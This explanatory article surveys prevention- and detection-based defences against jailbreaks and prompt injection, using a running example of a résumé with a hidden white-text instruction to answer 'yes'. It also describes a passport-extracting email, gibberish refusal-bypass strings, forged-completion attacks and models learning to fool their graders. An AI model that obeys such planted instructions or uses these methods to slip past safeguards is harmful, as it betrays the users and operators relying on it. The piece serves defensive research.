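# Prevention-based and detection-based defences for large language models: what each can and cannot stop

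## What are the two kinds of defence, and what do they defend against?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. Developers train these models to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Companies build them into search engines, office software and agents, which are programs that act on the model's output, for instance by sending emails or changing files. Attackers use the text a model reads to take advantage of both kinds of training. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads on somebody else's behalf.

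Developers use two kinds of defence. A prevention-based defence is meant to make the system do its proper task, or refuse properly, even with the attack still in the input. A detection-based defence is meant to recognise the attack or its result, so that the system can block it, clean it up or pass it to a person. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formalised this division, and later work on prompt injection has largely kept it.

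### One string, several authors

Their example is a company that screens job applicants by machine. The hiring manager's application contains an instruction, s, which asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether the applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch (a machine-learning library). It also receives data, x, the text of the applicant's PDF résumé. The application joins the two end to end, written s ⊕ x, and sends the result to the model, f. The manager gets back f(s ⊕ x).

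An applicant with one year of experience should get a "no". Suppose this applicant adds a sentence to the résumé, in white letters on a white page, telling the model to answer yes. The manager doesn't see the sentence, but the conversion from PDF to text picks it up, and the model may well return "yes". Liu and colleagues call the manager's question the target task and the applicant's request the injected task. The attack is a function that takes the clean data and the injected task and returns contaminated data, x̃, which makes the application carry out the injected task instead of the target task. The applicant never touches the manager's instruction or the model, and doesn't need to have tried the application beforehand.

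This works because the model receives a single text with no reliable mark of who wrote which part. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. It compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Developers now tag each part of a chat model's input as coming from the system, the user or an outside tool. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with the instruction under one tag and the data under another, and their injections still succeeded. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that this happens because models identify the source of a passage more by its style than by its tag. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations,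 on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's.

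The same team used probes to measure this confusion in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the measured confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. This is good evidence that the confusion matters, although researchers can only probe models whose internals they can access.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user working against the intentions of the model's designer, usually to get content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the intentions of the user, who typically suffers the harm through leaked files, deleted data or unauthorised emails.

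A jailbreak succeeds when the model performs the task it was supposed to refuse, whereas a prompt injection succeeds when the model performs a task other than the one it was given. That other task may be harmless in itself. A filter that looks for dangerous content would flag neither the doctored résumé nor the model's reply of "yes".

Sources differ on where to draw the line between jailbreaking and prompt injection. NIST groups jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks", in which the main user is the attacker, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by an outsider who tampers with documents or web pages. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's report misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Willison (2024) later complained that people still say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking.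 He coined the term "prompt injection", and he applies it only when an application has joined trusted and untrusted text, according to the maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. A jailbreak doesn't require joined text, because it targets the model's own safety training.

Willison's test leaves a middle case. A user who tricks an application into revealing its developer's confidential instructions is attacking through joined text, but the user is the attacker and the application's owner is the victim. Liu and colleagues mention such attacks but set them aside because the attacker must query the application, which a job applicant usually cannot do. They defined the two kinds of defence for the narrower sense, in which an outsider attacks and the user is the victim.

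### The two definitions

They define a prevention-based defence as one that redesigns the instruction or processes the data beforehand so that the application still accomplishes the target task when the data is contaminated. In other words, f(s ⊕ x̃) should give the same answer as f(s ⊕ x). For the doctored résumé, that answer is "no".

A detection-based defence only has to decide whether the data is contaminated. Liu and colleagues write it as a function h, where h(x) = 1 if the detector flags the data and h(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The correct output for the doctored résumé is 1, but the manager's question about PyTorch remains unanswered, and somebody has to decide what happens to the application. Liu and colleagues count this as a limitation of the whole approach, because without a way to recover the clean data, even a successful detection ends in a denial of service. An attacker who only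 wants to hold up the work therefore benefits even when the detector works perfectly. This limitation matters much less when defending against jailbreaks, because the person refused is the attacker and refusal is the correct result.

The study covered five defences of each kind, and none of the ten proved sufficient. All five preventive ones changed the text given to the model, for example by paraphrasing the data or repeating the instruction after it, and left the model itself unchanged. Prevention has since come to include methods that retrain the model. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) includes them in its definition of prevention as security by design, and defines detection as judging each piece of data at run time. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing such defences, uses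 nearly the same definitions and adds that every defender must also keep the system working on clean data. For detectors, its results omit how well the user's task went under attack, because a flagged input gets a rejection message instead of an answer.

Nasr and colleagues sort the twelve defences they attacked into four groups by technique. Two groups try to prevent attacks, through protective prompts or training on known attacks. The other two try to detect them, using separate classifier models or tests that check whether the data has disturbed a secret hidden from the attacker.

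### How to measure a defence

Nearly all of this work uses the same four measures. As an invented example, suppose the company receives 1,000 résumés, of which 900 are clean and 100 contain a planted instruction to answer yes.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal:

ASR = successful attacks / attempted attacks

If the undefended model obeys 80 of the 100 planted instructions, the rate is 80%.

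The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector flags. For a set X of clean items,

FPR = (1/|X|) Σ h(x), summed over every x in X

A detector that flags 18 of the 900 honest résumés has a false positive rate of 2%.

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that a detector misses. For a set C of contaminated items,

FNR = 1 − (1/|C|) Σ h(x̃), summed over every x̃ in C

If the detector flags 75 of the 100 doctored résumés, it misses 25%. Neither the miss rate nor the false positive rate is useful alone, because a detector could avoid missing any doctored résumés by flagging every résumé.

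Utility is how well the system does its ordinary work with the defence switched on. For a set D of test items x whose right answers y are known,

utility = (1/|D|) Σ M[f(s ⊕ x), y], summed over every pair (x, y) in D

Here M is the score for one answer, which is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no question and can be partial for something like a summary. Suppose the application judges 828 of the 900 clean résumés correctly (92%) without a defence, and 792 (88%) with one that paraphrases every résumé first. The defence then lowers utility by four percentage points.

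A detector's false negative rate equals the attack success rate of the system behind it only if the model obeys every attack the detector misses. If the detector misses 25 of 100 attacks and the model obeys 20 of those, the false negative rate is 25% but the attack success rate is 20%. The gap was wider in one test by Liu and colleagues, where a detector missed 53% of the contaminated items and the attack worked on about 75% of those, so roughly 40% of all attempts succeeded. Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026) nevertheless treat the two rates as the same in *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking*, and advise researchers that they need not report both.

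Attack success is harder to measure when the injected task is more difficult than printing a word, so Liu and colleagues report an "attack success value", the average score the model earns on the injected task. A model that is bad at the injected task will look safe on this measure, even if it abandoned the user's task immediately. To correct for this, they also use a matching rate, which compares the model's response under attack with its response when asked to do the injected task directly. Averaged over ten models, their strongest attack had an attack success value of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78.

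Jia and colleagues also criticise how some studies of preventive defences measure utility. These studies use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a strong model, acting as judge, prefers the defended model's response to that of a reference model. If the defended and undefended models have similar win rates, the researchers conclude that the defence did not reduce utility. But both models may perform poorly, and a weak reference model inflates both win rates equally. Measuring absolute utility against known answers would reveal this.

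Jia and colleagues also criticise the use of the "area under the curve" (AUC) to summarise detectors that give each text a score. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A company deploying a detector has to fix a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and a good AUC does not guarantee that anyone will find a good threshold in advance. The researchers found detectors with high AUCs that still had substantial error rates at the threshold in use.

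### What the attacker can reach

An attack success rate describes a defence against particular attackers, and so it depends on what those attackers could see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **Full weights.** The attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states, and can calculate how each change to the input would shift the output.
- **Output scores.** The attacker can send any input and gets back the probabilities that the model assigned to possible outputs, which show whether an attempt is getting warmer.
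- **Answers only.** The attacker sees the final text or verdict and nothing else.

The job applicant may have less than any of these. NIST lists "resource control", the power to alter documents that a model will read, as a capability separate from query access, and Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who has only resource control. The applicant can still do harm. NIST notes that attacks developed on open-weight models often work on closed ones, so an attacker can first test an attack on an open-weight model on their own computer.

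At the other end, NIST lists "model control", the power to change a model's parameters, either through a public fine-tuning service or because the weights are freely available. An attacker with this power can remove refusal behaviour by training the model further. This is a jailbreak threat; the applicant cannot change the company's copy of the model.

Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. These assumptions are standard in computer security, but they make the test severe, and a defence that fails it may still stop casual attackers.

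### Where the line blurs

Some defences find an injection, delete it, and let the model continue with the remaining text. Geng and colleagues test three of these, PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor, and count them as prevention because the user still gets an answer. These defences add the recovery step that Liu and colleagues found missing in 2023. But they still have to detect the injection, so they can make the same mistakes as a detector. They can miss an injection in a résumé, or delete legitimate text, such as a line of work experience from an honest applicant whose last job was writing prompts for chatbots.

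SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and refuses if most of the responses appear jailbroken. It combines prevention with detection, since the alterations are meant to break the attack and the vote among the responses is meant to recognise it.

Refusal training is even harder to classify as prevention or detection. Correia and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The resulting model must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so its weights contain something like the detector h(x), and a refusal serves as the alarm. It also makes the same errors as a detector, since a model trained too strictly refuses harmless questions. In one variant, the boundary between prevention and detection disappears, because developers train the model to label its own output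 as harmful or harmless and an ordinary filter then acts on the label.

Training against prompt injection raises the same doubt. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises a planted instruction as outside data, and so ignores it however it is phrased, from a model that has memorised what common attacks look like. They argue that current defences rely mostly on memorisation. If so, many defences classed as prevention are in effect detectors that nobody can inspect separately, and they should fail, like other detectors, on attacks unlike those in their training data.

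Rules on what an agent may do fit neither definition neatly. In Google's CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program, a second model that cannot take actions reads the untrusted data, and a custom interpreter checks each action against a security policy before it runs. The second model can still be fooled, but CaMeL limits the damage. Like a detector, it can refuse an action. It is closer to prevention, though, because the refusal depends on where the data came from and who may receive it, not on whether anything looks suspicious, and it aims to let the rest of the task go ahead.

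The most workable way to classify all of these defences is probably by what the user receives at the end. A defence is preventive if the system is meant to go on and finish the task, whatever classifiers it contains. It is detection-based if it produces a verdict that someone else must act on. Refusal training counts as prevention by this test only because refusing is the right way to finish the task when a request is harmful.

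Correia and colleagues sort defences by when they apply rather than as prevention or detection. Their review of 88 studies extends NIST's classification, whose main stages are training, evaluation and deployment, with separate groups for measures that limit the harm of bad outputs and for those aimed specifically at indirect injection. The deployment group includes protective prompts, rewritten inputs and filters, so it contains both prevention and detection. The evaluation group consists of ways to find out how vulnerable a system is, which don't protect it directly. The scheme is less helpful for predicting what happens when a defence fails, but it does show who can install one. Safety training requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents its model from a developer often lacks. Of the 88 defences in the review, 56 need neither retraining nor access to the model's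 internals.

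## How can marking or rewriting the input prevent an attack?

A company that rents its model from a developer cannot retrain it, but it controls the text it sends. In the résumé example, that text is s ⊕ x̃, the manager's question followed by the doctored résumé. The defences in this section change the question, the résumé or the way the application joins them, and leave the model f unchanged.

### Warnings and delimiters

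The simplest measure, which Liu and colleagues call instructional prevention, is a warning. The developer adds a sentence to the manager's question saying that malicious users may try to change the instruction and that the model should follow the original regardless. If this works, the model treats the white sentence in the résumé as interference and still answers "no". But the warning doesn't mark where the résumé starts or ends, so the model has to work that out and also recognise what counts as an attempt to change the instruction.

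Such a warning seems to work best when the attack is blatant. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested one on InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 simulated cases in which an agent receives tool output containing a planted instruction. When the attacker told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, the warning cut the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 38.6% to 1.6%. When the attacker only planted a task, the rate fell from 34.4% to 28.6%. The applicant's sentence is of the second kind, since it just asks for a yes.

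Delimiters are symbols that mark where the data begins and ends. Liu and colleagues put the data between sets of three single quotes, and also tried XML tags and random sequences. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft version in which the developer also tells the model that the résumé will appear between the symbols and that it must never obey an instruction found there. This supplies the boundary that plain joining leaves out, though the model still has to respect it. In one test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a warning alone barely changed an attack success rate of around 60%, while a warning with delimiters halved it. Hines and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them too.

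An agent reads new outside text every time it uses a tool, so the application has to mark that text each time. *RAISED* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer states the rule once in the system prompt and the application wraps each tool's response in the symbols as it arrives.

### Marking the text throughout

Hines and colleagues group delimiters with two stronger methods under the name spotlighting. The stronger methods transform the untrusted text so that every part of it shows where it came from, instead of marking only its edges.

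In datamarking, the application replaces each space in the résumé with an unusual character and tells the model that text marked this way is data. A line might reach the model as "Software^engineer,^2023^to^2024". The planted sentence gets the same marks, wherever the applicant hid it. The model still has to understand the marked text without following any instructions in it.

In encoding, the application converts the whole résumé into a scheme such as base64, an unreadable run of letters and digits that looks nothing like the manager's question. The model then has to decode the résumé and find the applicant's PyTorch experience without acting on any instruction in the decoded text.

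Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents with planted instructions to reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it completely displaced the user's task. When the task was summarising, datamarking lowered the success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to zero. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding greatly reduced the performance of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which sometimes decoded the text wrongly or made things up, while GPT-4 mostly coped. A decoding error in one date could add two years to an honest applicant's experience, so the researchers recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They also acknowledge that the keyword attack is simple.

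The marks should be hard to predict, so Hines and colleagues suggest drawing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing it, which is one in 24.3 million for five characters from a set of 30. Hines and colleagues also recommend placing the marks at random points in the text instead of at the spaces, because a passage without spaces would otherwise carry no marks.

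Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting works. Their intuition is that the marks make the boundary between instruction and data more obvious. They compare spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same wire as callers' voices but at different frequencies. The separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but callers could still make free calls by imitating the tones.

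Experiments at Google DeepMind suggest another explanation. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of spotlighting that inserts a special token after every eight characters of an incoming email. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which a model divides text.) The researchers concluded that it worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, so they doubt it would work well in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word. If they are right, this version has more in common with the rewriting defences below than with a label. The explanation may apply less well to datamarking, which mostly puts its marks between words.

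### Repeating the task after the data

In sandwiching, the application puts the manager's question both before and after the résumé, so the model receives s ⊕ x̃ ⊕ s. The second copy reminds the model that its task is to say whether this applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch. If the white sentence has drawn the model away from that task, the reminder should draw it back.

Repeating the task after the input relies on the model giving special weight to whatever it read last. Attackers benefit from the same tendency. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, found that injections are most effective at the end of a document. In an agent, *RAISED* explains, the application has to repeat the task after every tool response, because otherwise the model would read the response last. An agent that makes twenty tool calls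 therefore has twenty extra copies of the task in its context.

The position of a warning also makes a large difference. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 1.5 Flash with an email written to extract the user's passport number, and gave the model a short description of prompt injection at different points in the prompt. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time without the description and 98.2% of the time with it in the system instruction, before the email. Putting the description after the email reduced the rate to 63.4%, and adding one example of a model resisting an attack reduced it to 19.8%. However, these later placements also lowered the quality score for summaries of harmless emails, from 0.29 without the defence to between 0.20 and 0.12 with it, so text placed there can distract the model from the user's request as well as the attacker's.

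A warning at the end of the prompt can also be too broad. On the newer Gemini 2.0, the most effective change to the prompt was a closing instruction not to reveal the user's private information. Shi and colleagues point out that this is hard to use in a real product, because a user may want the assistant to send a passport number to someone they trust.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

The measures so far leave the attacker's words in place and try to change how the model treats them. Paraphrasing changes the words, and retokenisation changes how they are split into tokens. Both first appeared as defences against jailbreaks. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested them on prompts ending in a mostly gibberish string of 20 tokens, which a computer search had found to stop models from refusing.

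In a paraphrasing defence, the application asks another model to reword the prompt and passes on only the new version. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the exact wording. A gibberish attack string has no meaning to keep, so it disappears or arrives garbled.

With the string attached, Vicuna, an open-weight model, complied with 79% of the harmful requests. After paraphrasing, it complied with 5%, the same rate as when the researchers made the requests without the string. Guanaco's rate fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without the string. Alpaca's rate fell only from 96% to 88%, because it complied with 95% of the requests even without the string. Paraphrasing removed the string but mostly kept the request, so the result depended on whether the model would refuse the request itself. Alpaca's small improvement came from the paraphraser, which sometimes recognised a harmful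 request and declined to reword it.

Liu and colleagues adapted the method to prompt injection by paraphrasing the data. They expected this to scramble the parts of an elaborate attack, such as a false announcement that the task is complete followed by a new instruction. The applicant's sentence in white text has no such parts, so a faithful paraphraser would keep it. The paraphraser might turn the command into a statement that the applicant would like the answer to be yes, which could be easier for the model to ignore, but it might also leave the command as it is.

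Even so, some plain-language attacks depend on their exact phrasing. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind used paraphrasing to protect Gemini 1.5 Flash from three automated attack methods. It lowered the success rate of one method, which produces random-looking strings, from 84.4% to zero. The other two methods write ordinary sentences. The success rate of one fell from 97.6% to 1%, but that of the other fell only from 82.4% to 40%. Paraphrasing helped only marginally on Gemini 2.0, and the researchers warn that results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

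A paraphraser cannot distinguish wording that an attacker chose carefully from wording that matters to the user, so the rewriting that disrupts attacks also damages clean data. If an honest applicant writes "one year of PyTorch, two of TensorFlow" and the paraphraser condenses this to three years with machine-learning libraries, the right answer to the manager's question changes. On a benchmark of ordinary instructions, paraphrasing lowered Guanaco's performance by about 15%, and Vicuna's and Alpaca's by around 10%. Part of the loss probably came from ChatGPT, the paraphraser, occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it. This is also a security problem, because the paraphraser reads the untrusted text and can follow instructions in it. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind found no loss of quality in summaries of harmless emails, but they suspect that their data contained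 too few detailed prompts to reveal one.

Retokenisation is a gentler defence that keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens. A tokeniser normally builds tokens by merging characters into common fragments. BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges, so "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". The model then receives a different sequence from the one the attacker's search had optimised. Skipping 40% of the merges worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco, but a third model, Falcon, did not benefit.

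Liu and colleagues note that BPE-dropout keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, which makes it poorly suited to defending against the doctored résumé. A short request to answer yes consists of common words and would stay almost intact, while the names of software libraries would be split. BPE-dropout moderately reduced performance in ordinary use, lowering Vicuna's win rate against a reference model from 54.4% to 47.6%. A less expected effect was that models became more likely to comply with harmful requests that contained no attack string. Developers train refusals on normally tokenised text, and refusals apparently weaken when the tokens are unfamiliar.

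### Removing the injected part

A sanitiser is meant to remove the attack and keep everything else. The name comes from web security, where programs strip dangerous characters from form input before it reaches a database. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PISanitizer* that a fixed rule cannot do this for prompts. No particular characters distinguish an instruction from data, so a sanitiser has to work from the meaning of the text.

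*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves that judgement to a general-purpose model. The application asks the model whether the data contains an injected prompt and, if it does, has the model copy it out. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the application searches the data for the same words in the same order, allows any characters between them, and deletes the match. The model can also use the manager's question as a guide, because a demand for a particular answer does not belong in a work history. A model can do this well even if it is easy to hijack. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 missed only 0.13% of the contaminated items when used as the guard. Recognising an injected instruction therefore seems easier than ignoring one, at least for the four fixed attack templates in that test.

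Wang and colleagues instead trained a small model, DataFilter, to copy out the data without the injection. It reads the trusted instruction s and the data x̃, and its training minimises

L = −log p(x_clean | s, x̃)

which is small when the filter assigns a high probability to the correct clean text. The researchers began with about 19,000 harmless examples, each with an instruction and some data. They used every example in its clean form, so that the filter would learn to leave innocent text alone, and in three contaminated versions. Simply deleting every command would have been easier, but some commands belong in the data, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. The filter sees the user's instruction so that it can tell the difference.

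Copying a whole document can introduce errors. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes invented an ending after removing an injection, or repeated the text endlessly. The researchers addressed the first problem by training on documents that stop abruptly, and the second by adding a special token to mark the end of the data.

PISanitizer, by contrast, uses a signal from inside a model. The application gives the résumé to a small open-weight model with an order to do whatever the text asks, and lets it produce a single token. It then examines the attention weights, numbers that show how strongly the model drew on each earlier token in producing the new one. If the model is following the white sentence, the weights on that sentence should be high. For each token k in the résumé, the score is

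s_k = max over layers l of (1/H) Σ a_k(l, h), summed over the H attention heads h in layer l

Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer that compute attention weights. Averaging across heads smooths out differences between them, and taking the maximum across layers keeps a strong signal in one layer from being diluted by the others. The sanitiser then smooths the scores along the text and merges neighbouring peaks, because an instruction is usually a continuous run of words. It deletes the highest-scoring run if its score exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process up to five times in case there are several injections.

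Geng and colleagues, who developed PISanitizer, argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma, because the more compelling an injection is, the more attention it draws and the more likely it is to be caught. The argument depends on the small model and the protected model responding to the same text. An instruction that only the protected model follows would draw less attention in the small one.

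Sanitisers also differ in how much they cut. Chen and colleagues compared deleting every sentence that a detector flags with training a model to extract the exact span of the injected instruction. Deleting sentences worked better overall, but extraction was better at removing injections at the end of a document. They trained the extraction model only on contaminated documents, so a detector must first check whether a document contains an injection.

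If a sanitiser removes the white sentence, the manager still gets a "no", whereas blocking the résumé would leave the question unanswered. Shi and colleagues prefer removal in PromptArmor because rejecting an input disrupts whatever depends on the answer. However, the manager may never learn that the applicant tried to cheat unless the software records what it deleted.

### Cost, access and silent failure

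A developer can add any of these defences without retraining the protected model or having access to its weights. DataFilter and PISanitizer use the weights of a small model, but the developer can download that model separately and place it in front of a commercial one. PromptArmor needs no training and should improve as general-purpose models improve.

A warning adds a sentence or two to the prompt. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that their version of spotlighting roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted part of a prompt, typically adding 100 to 200. Paraphrasing requires a call to a second model, which must finish before the main model can start. Sanitising causes a similar delay, about 1.8 seconds for PISanitizer on a text of several thousand tokens.

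When any defence in this group fails, nobody finds out. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *BASIS* about delimiters, sandwiching and warnings, which make attacks less likely to succeed but give no signal when they fail on a particular input. If the applicant's sentence gets past a warning and a set of delimiters, the manager sees "yes", as for a qualified applicant. A sanitiser that misses the sentence passes the résumé on unchanged, as it would an honest one. Qin and colleagues built probes that predict from a model's attention whether it is about to follow an injection, but a company that rents its model usually cannot use them.

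## How can training make the model itself resist?

A developer who holds a model's weights can change f itself instead of its input text. In training, the developer gives the model example inputs, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. For the doctored résumé, the goal is a model that reads the white sentence and still answers "no".

### Refusing harmful requests

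Refusal training is the standard defence against jailbreaks. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, here harmful requests paired with refusals. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use this method to reward both helpfulness and caution, and these goals conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) point out in *IH-Challenge* that training a model to follow instructions can also make it more likely to comply with malicious requests, while safety training often makes it refuse harmless ones.

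Trained refusals also depend on how a request looks. The gibberish strings that got past Vicuna's refusals did not change the requests themselves, but they made the inputs look unlike those the model had learned to refuse.

Refusal training does very little against prompt injection. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, two open-weight models whose developers had already given them safety training. The strongest injections succeeded 89% and 97% of the time. An injected request to answer "yes" isn't harmful, so refusal training doesn't teach the model to reject it.

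Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also target harmful content, but they work on the model's internal states as it writes. Attackers can phrase a harmful request in endless ways. To write the answer, though, the model has to represent the harmful content internally, and those representations should be much alike whichever prompt led to them. The developer collects harmful texts, x_harm, and ordinary texts, x_ok. If h₀(x) stands for the original model's activations on a text and h(x) for those of the model in training, the method minimises

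L = a · max(0, cos(h₀(x_harm), h(x_harm))) + b · ‖h₀(x_ok) − h(x_ok)‖

Here cos is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The term weighted by a pushes the model's states on harmful text away from where they used to be, and the term weighted by b keeps its states on ordinary text in place. If a jailbreak gets the trained model to begin a harmful answer, the model should stop partway or start producing nonsense. The developer doesn't need to foresee the wording of the attack, but does need examples of the content to block. The method therefore can't stop the résumé attack, where the attacker wants only the word "yes".

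### Ranking instructions by source

To resist injection, a model has to learn whose instructions to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes ranking the developer's system message first, the user's message second, and text from tools, such as web pages, last. The paper compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

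A model should follow some lower-ranked instructions. A car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues called harmless instructions "aligned" and the others "misaligned", and made training data for both. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For misaligned ones, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. To simulate injections, they had another model plant instructions in search results and rewarded it whenever it confused the target model. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as misaligned, which is the rule the hiring manager needs for résumés.

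They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version not trained on it. Robustness improved on every test, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack kept out of training, including jailbreaks. Explaining the ranking in the system message, without training, worked much less well. The trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. OpenAI deployed the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. Jia and colleagues later found the defence vulnerable even to existing attacks, and more so to adaptive ones.

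OpenAI has since added a rank for developers between system and user, and Guo and colleagues state the rule more exactly. Take the instructions from the highest rank down, and let C_i be the set of answers that satisfy instruction i. The set of answers still allowed is then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_{i−1} if they do not

In the doctored résumé, the correct answer to the manager's question is "no", but the white sentence requires "yes". The model can't satisfy both, so it should ignore the white sentence. Read literally, however, the rule still allows instructions that add to the task without contradicting it, and attackers can use those too.

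It is hard to train this rule into a model without accidentally teaching it something else. A model can fail a test because the task was difficult, or pass by refusing whenever it sees a password. If another model does the marking, the trained model can learn to fool the marker. Guo and colleagues therefore chose easy tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, and had a short program mark each answer. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusals of these as failures. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails wrote a conflicting message for each task, tried it on the current version of the target model, and revised it within a fixed budget.

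Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against human attackers who adapted to it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores in science and mathematics held steady, but the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

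*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the ranking finer by training a model on five ranks, and it penalises more severe violations more heavily. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes another approach, which gives each rank its own embedding (the set of numbers a model uses to represent a token), so that every word of a tool's output carries its rank.

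All of these methods rely on the software around the model to assign the ranks correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a mistake there is serious because developers have trained the model to give more weight to text with a privileged label, whoever wrote it. If the company's software pastes the résumé into the user's message, the white sentence ranks as high as the manager's question.

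### StruQ: a separate channel for data

StruQ is a simpler scheme with only two ranks, instruction and data, and software that makes the boundary between them hard to forge. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) also uses the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé. The application no longer joins s and x̃ itself, but passes them separately to a program called the front end.

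The front end separates the two parts with tokens that the tokeniser reserves for this purpose, rather than with quotation marks or XML tags, which an applicant could type into a résumé. The applicant could still type text that the tokeniser converts into a reserved token, so the front end deletes any such text. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one forged separator can join the pieces of another.

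The model then has to learn what the separators mean. Chen and colleagues start from a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. They regard ordinary instruction tuning as a main cause of prompt injection, because it teaches a model to obey instructions wherever they appear. Their version uses three kinds of example:

- Half of the examples are clean.
- In a quarter, the data also contains the instruction from some other example.
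- In the last quarter, the data contains a forged answer and then a new instruction, to imitate attacks that pretend the task is already finished.

The correct response always answers the real instruction. The separators are new to the model, so the researchers initialise each one with the embedding of the ordinary word it replaces. Without this, the model's answers were noticeably worse.

The tests used Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. The best hand-written attack had succeeded 96% of the time before training, and afterwards none succeeded more than 2% of the time. Llama's win rate against a reference model barely changed, from 67.2% to 67.6%, and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. Automated attacks succeeded more often. The success rate of one, in which an attacker model keeps refining its injections, fell from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Another, which uses the model's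 weights to work out which tokens to change, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

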